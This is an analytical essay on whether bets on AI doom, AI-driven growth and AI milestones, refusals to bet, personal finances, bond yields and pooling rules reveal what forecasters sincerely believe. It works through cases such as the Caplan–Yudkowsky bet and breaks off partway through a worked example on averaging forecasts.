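The usual argument for bets as a test of sincerity comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok's *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), which defended the election forecaster Nate Silver after The New York Times' public editor criticized him for offering to bet on his own forecast. A columnist can exaggerate a probability for free, but someone who bets at exaggerated odds loses money on average. In *Bets and Beliefs*, on Marginal Revolution, he added that betting makes people think more carefully and state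 their claims more precisely.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Why Do Bets Look Bad*, on Overcoming Bias, that people would make fewer insincere claims if listeners gave extra respect to claims backed by an offer to bet. He suggested that few groups do this because betting can look confrontational, impulsive or greedy. People have also learned from sports betting to see bets as displays of loyalty. This is a problem for using bets to test sincerity, because expressive forecasts are displays of loyalty too. Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, thinks small personal bets are mostly like supporting a team and give no special insight into what people believe.

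When readers objected that a bet can just be a way of paying to persuade others, Hanson replied that, other things being equal, people bet more when they believe more strongly. That is probably true on average, but other things are rarely equal between two people, so we can't infer what one person believes from a single bet.

The design of the bet also matters. According to Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, Tabarrok wanted the newspaper to bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choosing the side at random and keeping it secret until after the election. This would stop Silver from wanting either candidate to win, but it wouldn't necessarily punish exaggeration. Suppose he believes p and reports q, and the newspaper buys him a $1 share in one candidate or the other at the reported odds. His expected gain is

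½(p − q) + ½(q − p) = 0,

whatever he reports. Exaggeration costs him money only if someone who disagrees with him can choose which side to take.

### Hedges and worthless winnings

In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), the economics blogger Noah Smith described two bets he had made on US inflation. Brad DeLong gave him 50-to-1 odds against inflation exceeding 5% by July 2015. Taken alone, Smith's acceptance suggests that he put the chance of high inflation above 2%. But he had also bet Patrick Chovanec that inflation would stay under 5%, at odds of only 25 to 1. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would win the equivalent of 50 pizza dinners and owe 25. Otherwise he would win one and lose one. Since he couldn't lose overall, the bets didn't reveal how likely he thought high inflation was. He explained that he had made the bet with DeLong, which he would win only if inflation was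 high, largely to publicize how low inflation was.

Tabarrok replied that hedges like this are unusual because most bets have no matching bet on the other side. His point is fair for AI catastrophe, where it is hard to find even one person to take the other side. But people can also hedge against unhappiness. Smith said he might bet on a politician he disliked, so that he would at least make some money if she won.

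A harder problem is that money can be worth different amounts in different futures. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, imagines an expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win an election but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won. Her bets would mislead anyone who used them to predict the result.

The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe probability p, and a dollar after it is worth m times as much to her as a dollar otherwise. The most she should pay for a share that pays $1 if it happens is

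pm / (pm + 1 − p).

If a forecaster thinks a catastrophe is 50% likely and that money would be worth a tenth as much to her afterwards (m = 0.1), she should pay only 9 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. Someone who read that price as her probability would think she had exaggerated more than fivefold. Extinction markets have a worse problem, because m is zero and she shouldn't pay anything, however likely she thinks extinction is.

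### Paying the pessimist first

The optimist can solve the payment problem by giving the pessimist money today, and she repays more than she received if the world survives. If it ends, she will have had the use of the money. In a 2012 Econlib post, the economist Garett Jones compared this to writing an "uninsurance policy". Like an insurer, the pessimist receives money at the start, but she pays out only if things go well.

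In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with goals of its own hasn't ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

The bet looks like even odds, since Yudkowsky gains $100 if he is right and loses a net $100 if he is wrong. But he has the money for 13 years, so interest matters. If p is the probability that the world ends and r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), the bet is exactly fair when

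100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13.

Solving for p gives the implied probability:

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

At a real interest rate of 2%, $200 in 13 years is worth about $155 today. Yudkowsky breaks even if there is a 65% chance he has to pay it, which implies a 35% chance of the world ending. The table also covers two later bets by Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. Colbourn also has to repay twice what the optimist paid, adjusted for inflation, but after only about 3.7 years.

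| Real interest rate | Implied probability, Caplan–Yudkowsky (13 years) | Implied probability, Colbourn's two bets (about 3.7 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | Below zero | 29% |
| Rate at which it reaches zero | 5.5% | 21% |

A pessimist motivated only by money should accept the bet if she thinks catastrophe is more likely than the bet implies at her own interest rate, and an optimist with the same motive should accept if he thinks it is less likely than the bet implies at his. Those rates can differ greatly. Someone paying 20% real interest on a credit card should take Yudkowsky's side even if she thinks AI is harmless, because $100 of that debt would grow to about $1,070 by 2030 if left unpaid.

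The bet is also poor evidence that the optimist is confident. If Caplan could earn 2% elsewhere and trusted Yudkowsky to pay, he should have accepted even if he thought the world had a 30% chance of ending. Caplan said he saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, though he also called Yudkowsky's fears fanciful.

Comparing the bet with an ordinary loan shows that it is even less informative. In the comments on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. He wouldn't, so a mortgage already contains the same bet. *Loans are bets on doom* calculates that borrowing $100 and repaying $200 in ten years is the same as a loan at about 7.2% interest a year. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should do that instead, because her probability of doom affects how much she should want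 to borrow, but not which lender she should choose.

Yudkowsky warned that his side of the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability of catastrophe. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He therefore asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, half-seriously hoping to use Caplan's winning record to humanity's advantage.

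A commenter described an older bet with Yudkowsky that is more informative in one respect, because the upfront payment was too small to explain much of its appeal. The commenter paid him $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates superintelligent AI with goals of its own and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted if he thought the chance of both was below 1%. But someone who thought superintelligence would never arrive should have accepted too, so accepting the bet doesn't by itself show whether a person is extremely pessimistic or thinks the technology is impossible.

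### Stakes that cost less than publicity

Colbourn accepted the same terms for a larger amount in April 2026, according to *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes $500 in constant dollars on January 1, 2030, which Caplan noted would now double his money in under four years. At a 5% real rate, the implied probability is 40%, compared with 6% for the 2017 bet. If Colbourn cared only about the money, his acceptance would therefore be much stronger evidence of alarm.

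The amounts are too small to assume that the bettors believed in the risk. Discounted at 5% a year, $500 in 2030 was worth about $417 when Colbourn accepted. If he had privately thought there was no risk, taking the bet would have cost him $167. The same calculation for Yudkowsky's bet, at 2%, gives a cost of $55. Many people would pay that for an announcement on a popular economics blog, and a reader of the 2017 post complained that the sums were trivial compared with the bettors' incomes.

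Tabarrok points to evidence that small bets change what people say. The survey experiments with American partisans support him, since prizes worth about 17 cents per answer halved the gap between the parties' answers. But those respondents answered in private. A public bet gives both people an audience, so it can both reward and penalize an expressive or advocacy-driven forecast.

### Ten thousand euros for a campaign

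A much larger bet shows how advocacy can become the main purpose. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes Grilo paying €10,000 on Colbourn's behalf. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028 to Grilo or an organization he chooses.

Grilo sent the €10,000 straight to PauseAI. Colbourn said his main reason for betting was to reduce the likelihood of doom, and that the money was worth far more to PauseAI at the time than twice as much would be in 2028. If that's true, he should have accepted the bet even without seeing any chance of extinction before 2028. The bet is still a sign that he takes the danger seriously, since he would otherwise have little reason to value PauseAI so highly, but it doesn't show what probability he gives to extinction by the deadline.

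Grilo, the optimist, guessed that the annual risk of extinction was one in ten million. He too had a cause, and planned to give his winnings to an animal charity. He expected the bet to raise about $8,700 more for animal welfare than giving the money immediately would.

Other forum members debated whether this was a good use of betting. One argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 for PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, but that he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, though the rate could rise and he could lose his collateral. At a steady 10%, he would owe about €14,200 in January 2028. With 3% inflation, the bet will cost him about €22,300 if humanity survives, so he was willing to pay roughly €8,000 more to avoid the loan's risks and get the benefits of a public bet.

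Colbourn openly counted publicity among those benefits. He said it would be a win if the attention persuaded even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did. He also thought betting against someone hostile to his concerns would send a stronger message than betting against a fellow member of the effective altruism community. One commenter thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a statement of belief when its real benefit was marketing. Another replied that the long comment thread was evidence that the bet had been good for Colbourn.

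Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. He gave about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay it because of doom, and expected his investments to more than double by the deadline. This defense is coherent, but it makes the bet less informative, because someone who expects to double his money after inflation in under four years could accept the terms even if he put the probability of doom at zero. If Colbourn would otherwise have given PauseAI €10,000 himself, the bet also let him keep that money invested, which would have suited him whatever he thought of AI.

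### Default and the problem of saving the repayment

The optimist also risks the pessimist not paying. If p is the chance of catastrophe and d is the chance that she defaults if the world survives, his chance of repayment is (1 − p)(1 − d). Grilo calculated that he needed this chance to be 60%, assuming he could otherwise earn 5% a year. He expected to get 90% of the repayment on average. Since he thought extinction before 2028 was almost impossible, nearly all the missing 10% must reflect doubts about payment, so his taking the bet mainly shows that he trusted Colbourn to pay. If he had thought default was 50% likely, he should have refused, and a critic might have wrongly concluded that he was secretly afraid of AI.

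Jones suggested that a pessimist who receives $1 now might have to promise $2 in 12 years if she offers collateral, or $4 if she doesn't. Doubling the repayment compensates the optimist for a 50% chance of default. It also halves the chance of survival at which the pessimist breaks even, provided she intends to pay. Anyone inferring her belief from the terms therefore needs to know how much of the repayment covers the optimist's doubts about being repaid.

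Whether a bettor defaults can also depend on the belief the bet is meant to test. One forum member pointed out that a pessimist who still expects doom when the payment is due may think the money would do more good if spent on preventing it. Colbourn rejected this reasoning and said he valued his reputation more than the sums involved.

Legal guarantees are difficult to arrange. Colbourn offered a house as security, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) uses a conditional gift instead. In this arrangement, bruce donated $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, as long as more than a billion people were alive on each date. Colbourn therefore also owes nothing after a catastrophe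 that leaves a billion or fewer survivors, which the other bets would count as a win for the optimist. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if he expects to owe two-thirds of the $7,500 on average.

Setting money aside makes payment more certain, but it can remove the pessimist's reason to bet. Suppose she receives €10,000 and locks €20,000 of her own savings in an account until the deadline. If the world ends, she never gets the €20,000 back, and if it survives, she hands it over. Either way, ignoring interest and inflation, she is €10,000 worse off than if she had refused the bet. Yudkowsky raised this objection with Colbourn, and another commenter said Colbourn should donate his own money instead.

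The pessimist gains only if the repayment comes from money she wouldn't otherwise have spent before the deadline, such as future earnings, the value of a house she lives in, or savings kept in case the world survives. Colbourn planned to keep about half of his wealth for the long term because he thought there was about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. That makes sense given his beliefs, but a person who is 99% sure of doom, who has the most to gain from the advance, has little reason to keep savings that could secure the repayment.

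### Asking for the highest acceptable repayment

A researcher could learn more by privately asking each person for the largest repayment she would accept in exchange for $100 now, then drawing a repayment at random and making the deal only if that repayment was no higher than her limit. Overstating her limit might commit her to a deal she didn't want, and understating it might make her miss one she did. Keeping the answers private would remove the publicity that Colbourn valued.

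For a deadline three years away, someone who uses a 5% real interest rate and puts the risk at 5% should accept a repayment of up to $122. Someone who uses the same interest rate but puts the risk at 50% should accept up to $232. But someone who puts the risk at 5% and uses a 20% rate should accept up to $182, the same as someone who puts the risk at 36% and uses a 5% rate. The researcher could estimate each person's interest rate by also asking about a loan lasting a few months, since few people expect extinction that soon. This wouldn't solve the problem of default, and the stakes would still have to be large enough for people to take the choice seriously.

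### Betting on a policy instead

A pessimist could avoid prepayment by betting that governments will adopt a policy that makes survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new AI data centers. Money is more useful to her if the policy passes, because she is more likely to be alive to spend it. She should therefore be willing to accept worse odds than someone who thinks the policy makes no difference to survival.

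For example, suppose she gives the moratorium a 20% chance of passing. She expects a 90% chance of living to use the money if it passes and a 50% chance if it fails. The most she should pay for a share that pays $1 if it passes is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.31.

A bettor who fears AI and thinks a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing should pay up to 31 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it passes. The extra 11 cents reflect her fear, but an observer can't separate them from the price without knowing how likely she thinks the moratorium is. Someone else who pays 31 cents might think the moratorium is more likely to pass, or might want to show support for it.

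Money might not be worth more to her after a moratorium either. If the policy led to safe and abundant AI, she might need money less. The bet also gives her a reason to campaign for the moratorium and her opponent a reason to campaign against it. If many pessimists bet this way on a prediction market, they could push up the price and make the policy look more likely to pass than anyone believes.

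## Using bets on AI timelines, refusals to bet and personal finances as evidence of belief

Someone who bets on extinction has to be paid in advance because they couldn't collect afterwards, but bets on economic growth or AI abilities can be settled once the result is known. The table lists the main bets on growth and abilities, with the person who expected more from AI named first. The implied probabilities assume that a dollar is worth the same to that person whether they win or lose.

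| Bet | What the first side needs | Stakes, first side against second | Implied probability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US GDP per person grows 15% within a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% | Open |
| Barnett against Caplan | World output grows 30% in a year before 2043 | $500 against $2,000, in shares | 20% | Open |
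| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output quadruples or halves from its 2024 level by the end of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% | Open |
| Two forum members against Barnett and Besiroglu | AI passes at least two of seven milestones by 2026 or 2030 | Even, or 3 to 1 | 50% or 75% | Forum members won |
| Yudkowsky against Christiano | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | No money | None (they stated 16% and 8%) | AI won gold |
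| Brundage against Marcus | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% | Open |

### The $300,000 bet on explosive growth

In a post on X in August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed the largest of these bets, and the philosopher William MacAskill was among those who took the other side. The agreed terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) require real US GDP per person to rise at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from that peak means a rebound from a recession won't count.

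The fast-growth side risks $1 to win $4. Let p be the chance of the boom, and let w be the value of a dollar after a boom, compared with a dollar otherwise. The bet is worth taking if 4wp is more than 1 − p, so the break-even probability is

p = 1 / (1 + 4w).

If w is 1, this gives the 20% in the table. If everyone expects to be rich after a boom and a dollar is worth only half as much to them (w = 0.5), it gives 33%. The threshold is the same for Moll's side. He would be paying out in dollars that are worth less to him, so at w = 0.5 he should accept even if he gives the boom a 30% chance. He may therefore be less confident that there will be no boom than his 4-to-1 odds suggest, and MacAskill's side may be more confident that there will be one.

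Nobody knows the right value of w. The bet settles as soon as official data show the growth, when the average American may be only 15% richer than a year earlier. If a dollar loses value in proportion to income, w is 0.87 and the threshold is 22%. Someone who expects much more growth to follow might put w far lower, but someone who expects to lose her job to AI in the boom might need the money more than she does now. If her w is 2, she should accept the bet at any probability above 11%.

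If MacAskill wins, Moll will send $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to humanity, whereas the other four bettors would receive cash if they won. For MacAskill, w therefore depends on how much good that charity could do during a boom, when its work might be especially urgent or might come too late.

Nobody hands over money before the result, so interest rates matter much less than in a prepaid bet. But there is no escrow, so winners rely on the losers' honor. If a fast-growth bettor with w = 0.5 expects to receive only 80% of what he is owed, his threshold rises from 33% to 38%. The bet also gives no evidence about futures in which nobody is left to settle it. Someone who assigns 20% to extinction before 2034, 20% to a boom that people survive, and 60% to neither should treat the boom as 25% likely when she decides whether to bet.

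Betting insincerely would be expensive here, unlike in the small catastrophe bets. Andrew Ho stands to win $50,000 or lose $200,000. If he privately gave the boom a 40% chance, the bet would cost him an average of $50,000 at w = 1, or the equivalent of $10,000 at w = 0.5. Samuel Albanie took the other side, risking $25,000 to win $100,000. If he privately gave the boom a 10% chance, he would lose an average of $12,500 at w = 1 and more at w = 0.5. We don't know how rich either man is, but few people would pay that much to show which side they are on. Tabarrok, who calls a bet a tax on bullshit, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he thought both sides were sincere and that he sided with Moll.

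### Stakes that grow with the economy

The 2026 bet adjusts the payments for inflation but not for how much richer everyone has become. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a way to correct for that. In July 2023, he and Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI timelines, set their stakes in shares of the S&P 500 stock index because Caplan thought $2,000 would be trivial if Barnett was right. Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, for $1,000 in shares against $4,000.

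If shares are worth k times as much in a boom as otherwise, the break-even probability becomes 1/(1 + 4wk). Suppose a boom makes a dollar worth a fifth as much to Barnett (w = 0.2) but makes shares worth five times as much. The two effects cancel, and the break-even probability is 20% again. If shares only double, it is 38%. Shares might not rise at all, since a boom could also push up interest rates, which lowers the present value of future profits. Betting in shares is still better than betting in dollars, but it removes the distortion only if the rise in share prices exactly offsets the fall in the dollar's value to Barnett.

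Caplan's post also shows why one should check that a bettor has understood the terms. He asks how world output could more than double in a year, but Barnett needs growth of only 30% to win. Caplan might well have accepted the bet on its actual terms too, though his argument against a doubling is weaker evidence of how likely he thinks a 30% rise is.

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, is further complicated because Karnofsky wins if the world economy does either extremely well or extremely badly. Quadrupling by 2044 would take average growth of about 7% a year. If Karnofsky expects only a boom and w is 0.5, he breaks even at 29%. If he instead thinks a boom and a collapse are equally likely, and that a dollar after a collapse would be worth three times as much to him as normal, he breaks even at 10%. Since we don't know how he divides his probability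 between the two, we can't tell whether the 17% in the table is too high or too low.

The terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* also cancel the payment if either man dies before it is made, so Karnofsky gains nothing from a catastrophe that kills them both. Caplan also judges the outcome of his own bet, so Karnofsky must trust him a great deal, and someone who trusted him less should have refused the same odds.

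### Bets on what AI can do

Bets on AI abilities usually settle sooner and avoid most of the problem with money in a boom. But the test that settles the bet may turn out to be easier or harder than the ability people care about.

In April 2022 a forum post claimed there was more than a 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous abilities. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. They listed seven milestones, including Olympiad gold, high scores on several written tests and a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes. They would win if AI passed no more than one of them. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both at least two years before the earliest deadline.

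The people who expected faster progress were right about the milestones. Barnett later wrote that the bet had been a bad one even for someone with medium or long timelines, because the tests were easier than he had realized. He had believed from the start that there was a huge gap between doing well on a handful of tests and transforming the economy, and losing didn't refute that. His conduct is good evidence that he was sincere. He conceded when he could have waited, and a few months later he bet Caplan that explosive growth would happen. Someone who chose forecasts out of loyalty to the skeptics would have been unlikely to do either.

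Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky staked no money. In early 2022 Christiano published their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 Olympiads would be able to win gold at it, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano proposed that observers should adjust how much weight they gave each of them by the ratio of the probabilities they had assigned to the result:

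AI wins gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, in Yudkowsky's favor

AI doesn't win gold: 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.1, in Christiano's favor

He later softened this, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's gold-medal result in July 2025, and OpenAI also reported one. Christiano had written on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would concede if a credible announcement showed that an AI built before the contest had fully solved enough problems for gold. By that rule Yudkowsky won, although he too may have given gold less than even odds.

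Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result provided little information about progress. Both systems solved the same five problems out of six, just enough for gold, and those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. The unsolved problem was exceptionally hard. Christiano had put only 4% on AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years, so the 2025 result fit that forecast better.

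Christiano also explained how he reached his 8%. At first he thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate after looking at past problems, but he thinks it stayed too low because he wanted to be consistent with what he had already said. This is close to congenial inference, so a bet couldn't have revealed a different belief.

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would manage eight of ten tasks, which range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. At face value, the odds meant that Brundage should have accepted only if he thought the chance of this was at least 91%, and Marcus should have accepted if he thought it was any lower. Marcus and Brundage warn readers in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* not to infer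 Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which they say reflect Brundage's confidence.

Brundage's side of the bet is also weaker evidence of his beliefs than it looks. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charity. Suppose Brundage had privately given himself a 50% chance of winning and would have donated the $20,000 anyway. If he thought Marcus's charity would do 90% as much good as his own, his expected loss would have been equivalent to only about $900.

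Marcus's direct forecasts are better evidence of his view. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning, but that figure is almost two years old. The judges will decide the bet after the end of 2027.

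### What a refusal to bet shows

If accepting a bet is evidence of sincerity, refusing one must be evidence of insincerity, but it can be very weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 forecasters are sincere, and that 20% of the sincere ones and 5% of the others accept a bet at odds that match their public forecasts. Accepting then raises the probability that a forecaster is sincere from 50% to 80%, while refusing lowers it only to about 46%.

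| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 100 | 400 |
| Insincere | 25 | 475 |
| Share who are sincere | 80% | 46% |

Anyone who accepts the offer is now 80% likely to be sincere, up from 50%. But someone who refuses is still 46% likely to be sincere, because most sincere people refuse too. A refusal would be strong evidence of insincerity only if nearly every sincere person would accept. If 90% of sincere people and 10% of insincere people accepted, someone who refused would be only 10% likely to be sincere.

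Real offers are rarely that attractive. Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 version required the other side to stake $3 to win $1, which makes sense only for someone who sees at least a 75% chance of winning. The post they were answering had claimed "more than 30%", though for a more demanding event. One reader broadly agreed with the post but didn't want the bet. He was right to see no contradiction, since someone can think dangerous AI has a 30% chance and two of the milestones have a 60% chance, which is still too low to take the bet. Another reader pointed out that the winner would earn only a third of her stake over nearly eight years. If she had to set the money aside, her return would be under 4% a year even if she were certain to win.

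Two people who want to bet may also fail to agree on terms. Christiano offered to bet that there was more than a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky expected AI to end the world before such growth could happen, so he had little chance of winning until the end was near. Christiano called these terms unsatisfying, and they found no clear disagreement that would be resolved in time. An outsider who knew only that they had failed to agree on a growth bet might have suspected one of them of bluffing.

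Repeated refusals are more informative than a single one, but only if the reasons differ. Under the invented rates, each refusal multiplies the odds that a person is sincere by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. Ten independent refusals would reduce a 50% chance that she is sincere to 15%. But if she refuses all ten bets because she never gambles, the last nine refusals add no evidence.

Offering a bet can be expressive too, because an offer that nobody accepts costs nothing. A reader complained that people with long timelines could calmly make such offers and look wise, while those who feared catastrophe had better uses for their money. Barnett denied that he was trying to signal anything, and he did pay. Accepting a bet can also be expressive. A reader who accepted the 2030 version of the bet said his goal was to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously.

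When someone refuses a bet, it is more useful to ask what terms she would accept. If she says she would bet $500 at even odds on a particular milestone, and someone she trusts then offers those terms, a second refusal is much harder to explain. The same question works for a skeptic who calls AGI impossible but won't give 20-to-1 odds against it.

### Saving, borrowing and careers

People sometimes ask why anyone who fears AI has a pension. There is decent evidence that people who expect to die sooner invest less in their own future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these dangers were personal and well understood,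 and an uncertain risk from AI may affect behavior less.

A moderate p(doom) also shouldn't change saving very much. If someone gives AI a 10% chance of killing her by the end of 2040, her savings lose about 0.75% of their value to her each year, roughly what a slightly expensive fund manager charges. Even at 50%, the loss is about 4.8% a year. If her employer matches her pension contributions, each dollar immediately becomes two, so contributing is still worthwhile if she thinks she is more likely than not to live to spend the money. Having a pension is therefore weak evidence that someone who says 10% doesn't believe it, and somewhat better evidence that someone who says 99% doesn't.

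Someone who expects AI to cause an economic boom might save either more or less. She expects to be richer later, which is a reason to spend now. But *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes an incentive to save more if people's wealth when advanced AI arrives determines their share of what it produces. High savings can therefore mean that a person expects either nothing unusual from AI or an enormous change.

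A person who expects doom or riches before a loan is due should want to borrow, so borrowing looks like a cleaner test of belief. But she may, like Colbourn, be unable to get an ordinary bank loan. She also needs something worth buying now, and she will be left with the debt if she is wrong.

Career choices can involve far more money than bets. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a machine learning engineer offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years. He should be at least 91% sure to make that offer, but he can lose only $1,000. He says he can't afford a larger stake because he left a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety. If that cost him $100,000 a year (an invented figure), he has given up 300 times his stake.

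Giving up a salary to work on AI risk is strong evidence that someone takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts it at 5% could reasonably make the same sacrifice, since even a 5% risk to eight billion lives is worth a great deal of effort to reduce. People also change careers for interesting work or for colleagues they admire, and after giving up a salary they have a reason to keep believing it was worthwhile. Working for an AI company is just as ambiguous, because an employee may think the risk is small, or may think it is large and hope to reduce it from the inside.

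### Long-term interest rates

Bond investors have money at stake and no audience to impress, so their prices might provide a check on what AI forecasters say. Chow and colleagues start from a standard formula for the real interest rate:

r = ρ + σg.

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for the chance that they die; g is expected growth; and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. If people expect to die soon or to be much richer, they save less, and borrowers have to offer higher rates. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. The actual 30-year real rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

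Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong. Neither conclusion implies that forecasters with short timelines were insincere. Chow and colleagues point out that such forecasters could profit by borrowing cheaply or by betting on higher rates. But a bet on higher rates is useful to them only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings, so failing to make one is also weak evidence of insincerity.

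Some later evidence conflicts with the theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around AI model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. The formula predicts that yields should have risen.

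Read through a simple version of the standard model, the fall means that a typical release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. It is odd that good news about AI progress would do either. Other models explain the fall without it:

- The gains from AI may go mainly to people who own shares. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model has the safe interest rate falling almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.
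- AI may enrich wealthy households that save much of their income, which increases demand for safe bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, as Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest.

Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Their study is good evidence that investors take AI seriously. But if yields can fall when investors expect a boom, the low rates of 2022 don't show that investors weren't expecting one.

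Companies' spending may be a better guide to what their leaders believe. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the largest US technology firms are investing so much in AI that they must expect high economic growth, though with great uncertainty. An executive exaggerating only for publicity would be unlikely to spend that much. But a company might build data centers because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if it expects no effect on the wider economy. The paper's calculation also relies partly on the industry's own forecasts, so it can't fully test whether those forecasts are sincere.

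## Choosing a pooling rule when some forecasters exaggerate

When the publisher of a survey has to combine a hundred forecasts into one number, the pooling rule determines how far a few exaggerators can move it. The publisher can't check whether each forecaster is exaggerating by asking for a bet or looking at their retirement savings.

We can compare the rules using an invented panel of 100 people who each give a sincere forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The forecasts are 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, with twenty people giving each.

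The mean is

(1 + 3 + 5 + 10 + 20) / 5 = 7.8%.

For the median, we line everyone up from lowest to highest. The 50th and 51st people both say 5%, so the median is 5%.

A trimmed mean drops the most extreme answers at both ends before averaging. Dropping the lowest ten and the highest ten leaves

(10×1 + 20×3 + 20×5 + 20×10 + 10×20) / 80 = 7.1%.

For the log-odds average, we convert each answer to log odds, take the mean and convert it back to a probability. The five answers become −4.595, −3.476, −2.944, −2.197 and −1.386. Their mean is −2.920, which corresponds to a probability of 5.1%.

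Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds give different results even when nobody exaggerates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10% and a reader who doesn't know which one to trust. If she thinks each is equally likely to be right, her own probability is the mean, 5.5%. The log-odds average is 3.2%. Averaging log odds is appealing because it responds sensibly to shared evidence. If news doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too, which isn't true of the mean.

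The choice of pooling rule matters little on ordinary questions. One forecaster scored the rules on 847 resolved Metaculus questions and got average Brier scores of 0.130 for log odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. But probably few of those questions had a group trying to shift the pooled forecast.

### Ten advocates, then ten dismissers

Now replace two people from each group with advocates who write 90%. The mean doubles:

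0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 90 = 16.0%.

On the log-odds scale 90% is 2.197, so the log-odds average becomes

0.9 × (−2.920) + 0.1 × 2.197 = −2.408, or 8.3%.

The median stays at 5%, because 54 people still say 5% or less. The trimmed mean drops all ten advocates but rises anyway, from 7.1% to 8.7%:

(8×1 + 18×3 + 18×5 + 18×10 + 18×20) / 80 = 8.65%.

The advocates have used up the ten places at the top, so all 18 people at 20% now count, instead of ten.

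Dismissers who write 0.01% do their damage elsewhere. If ten of them replace the same ten people, the mean hardly notices:

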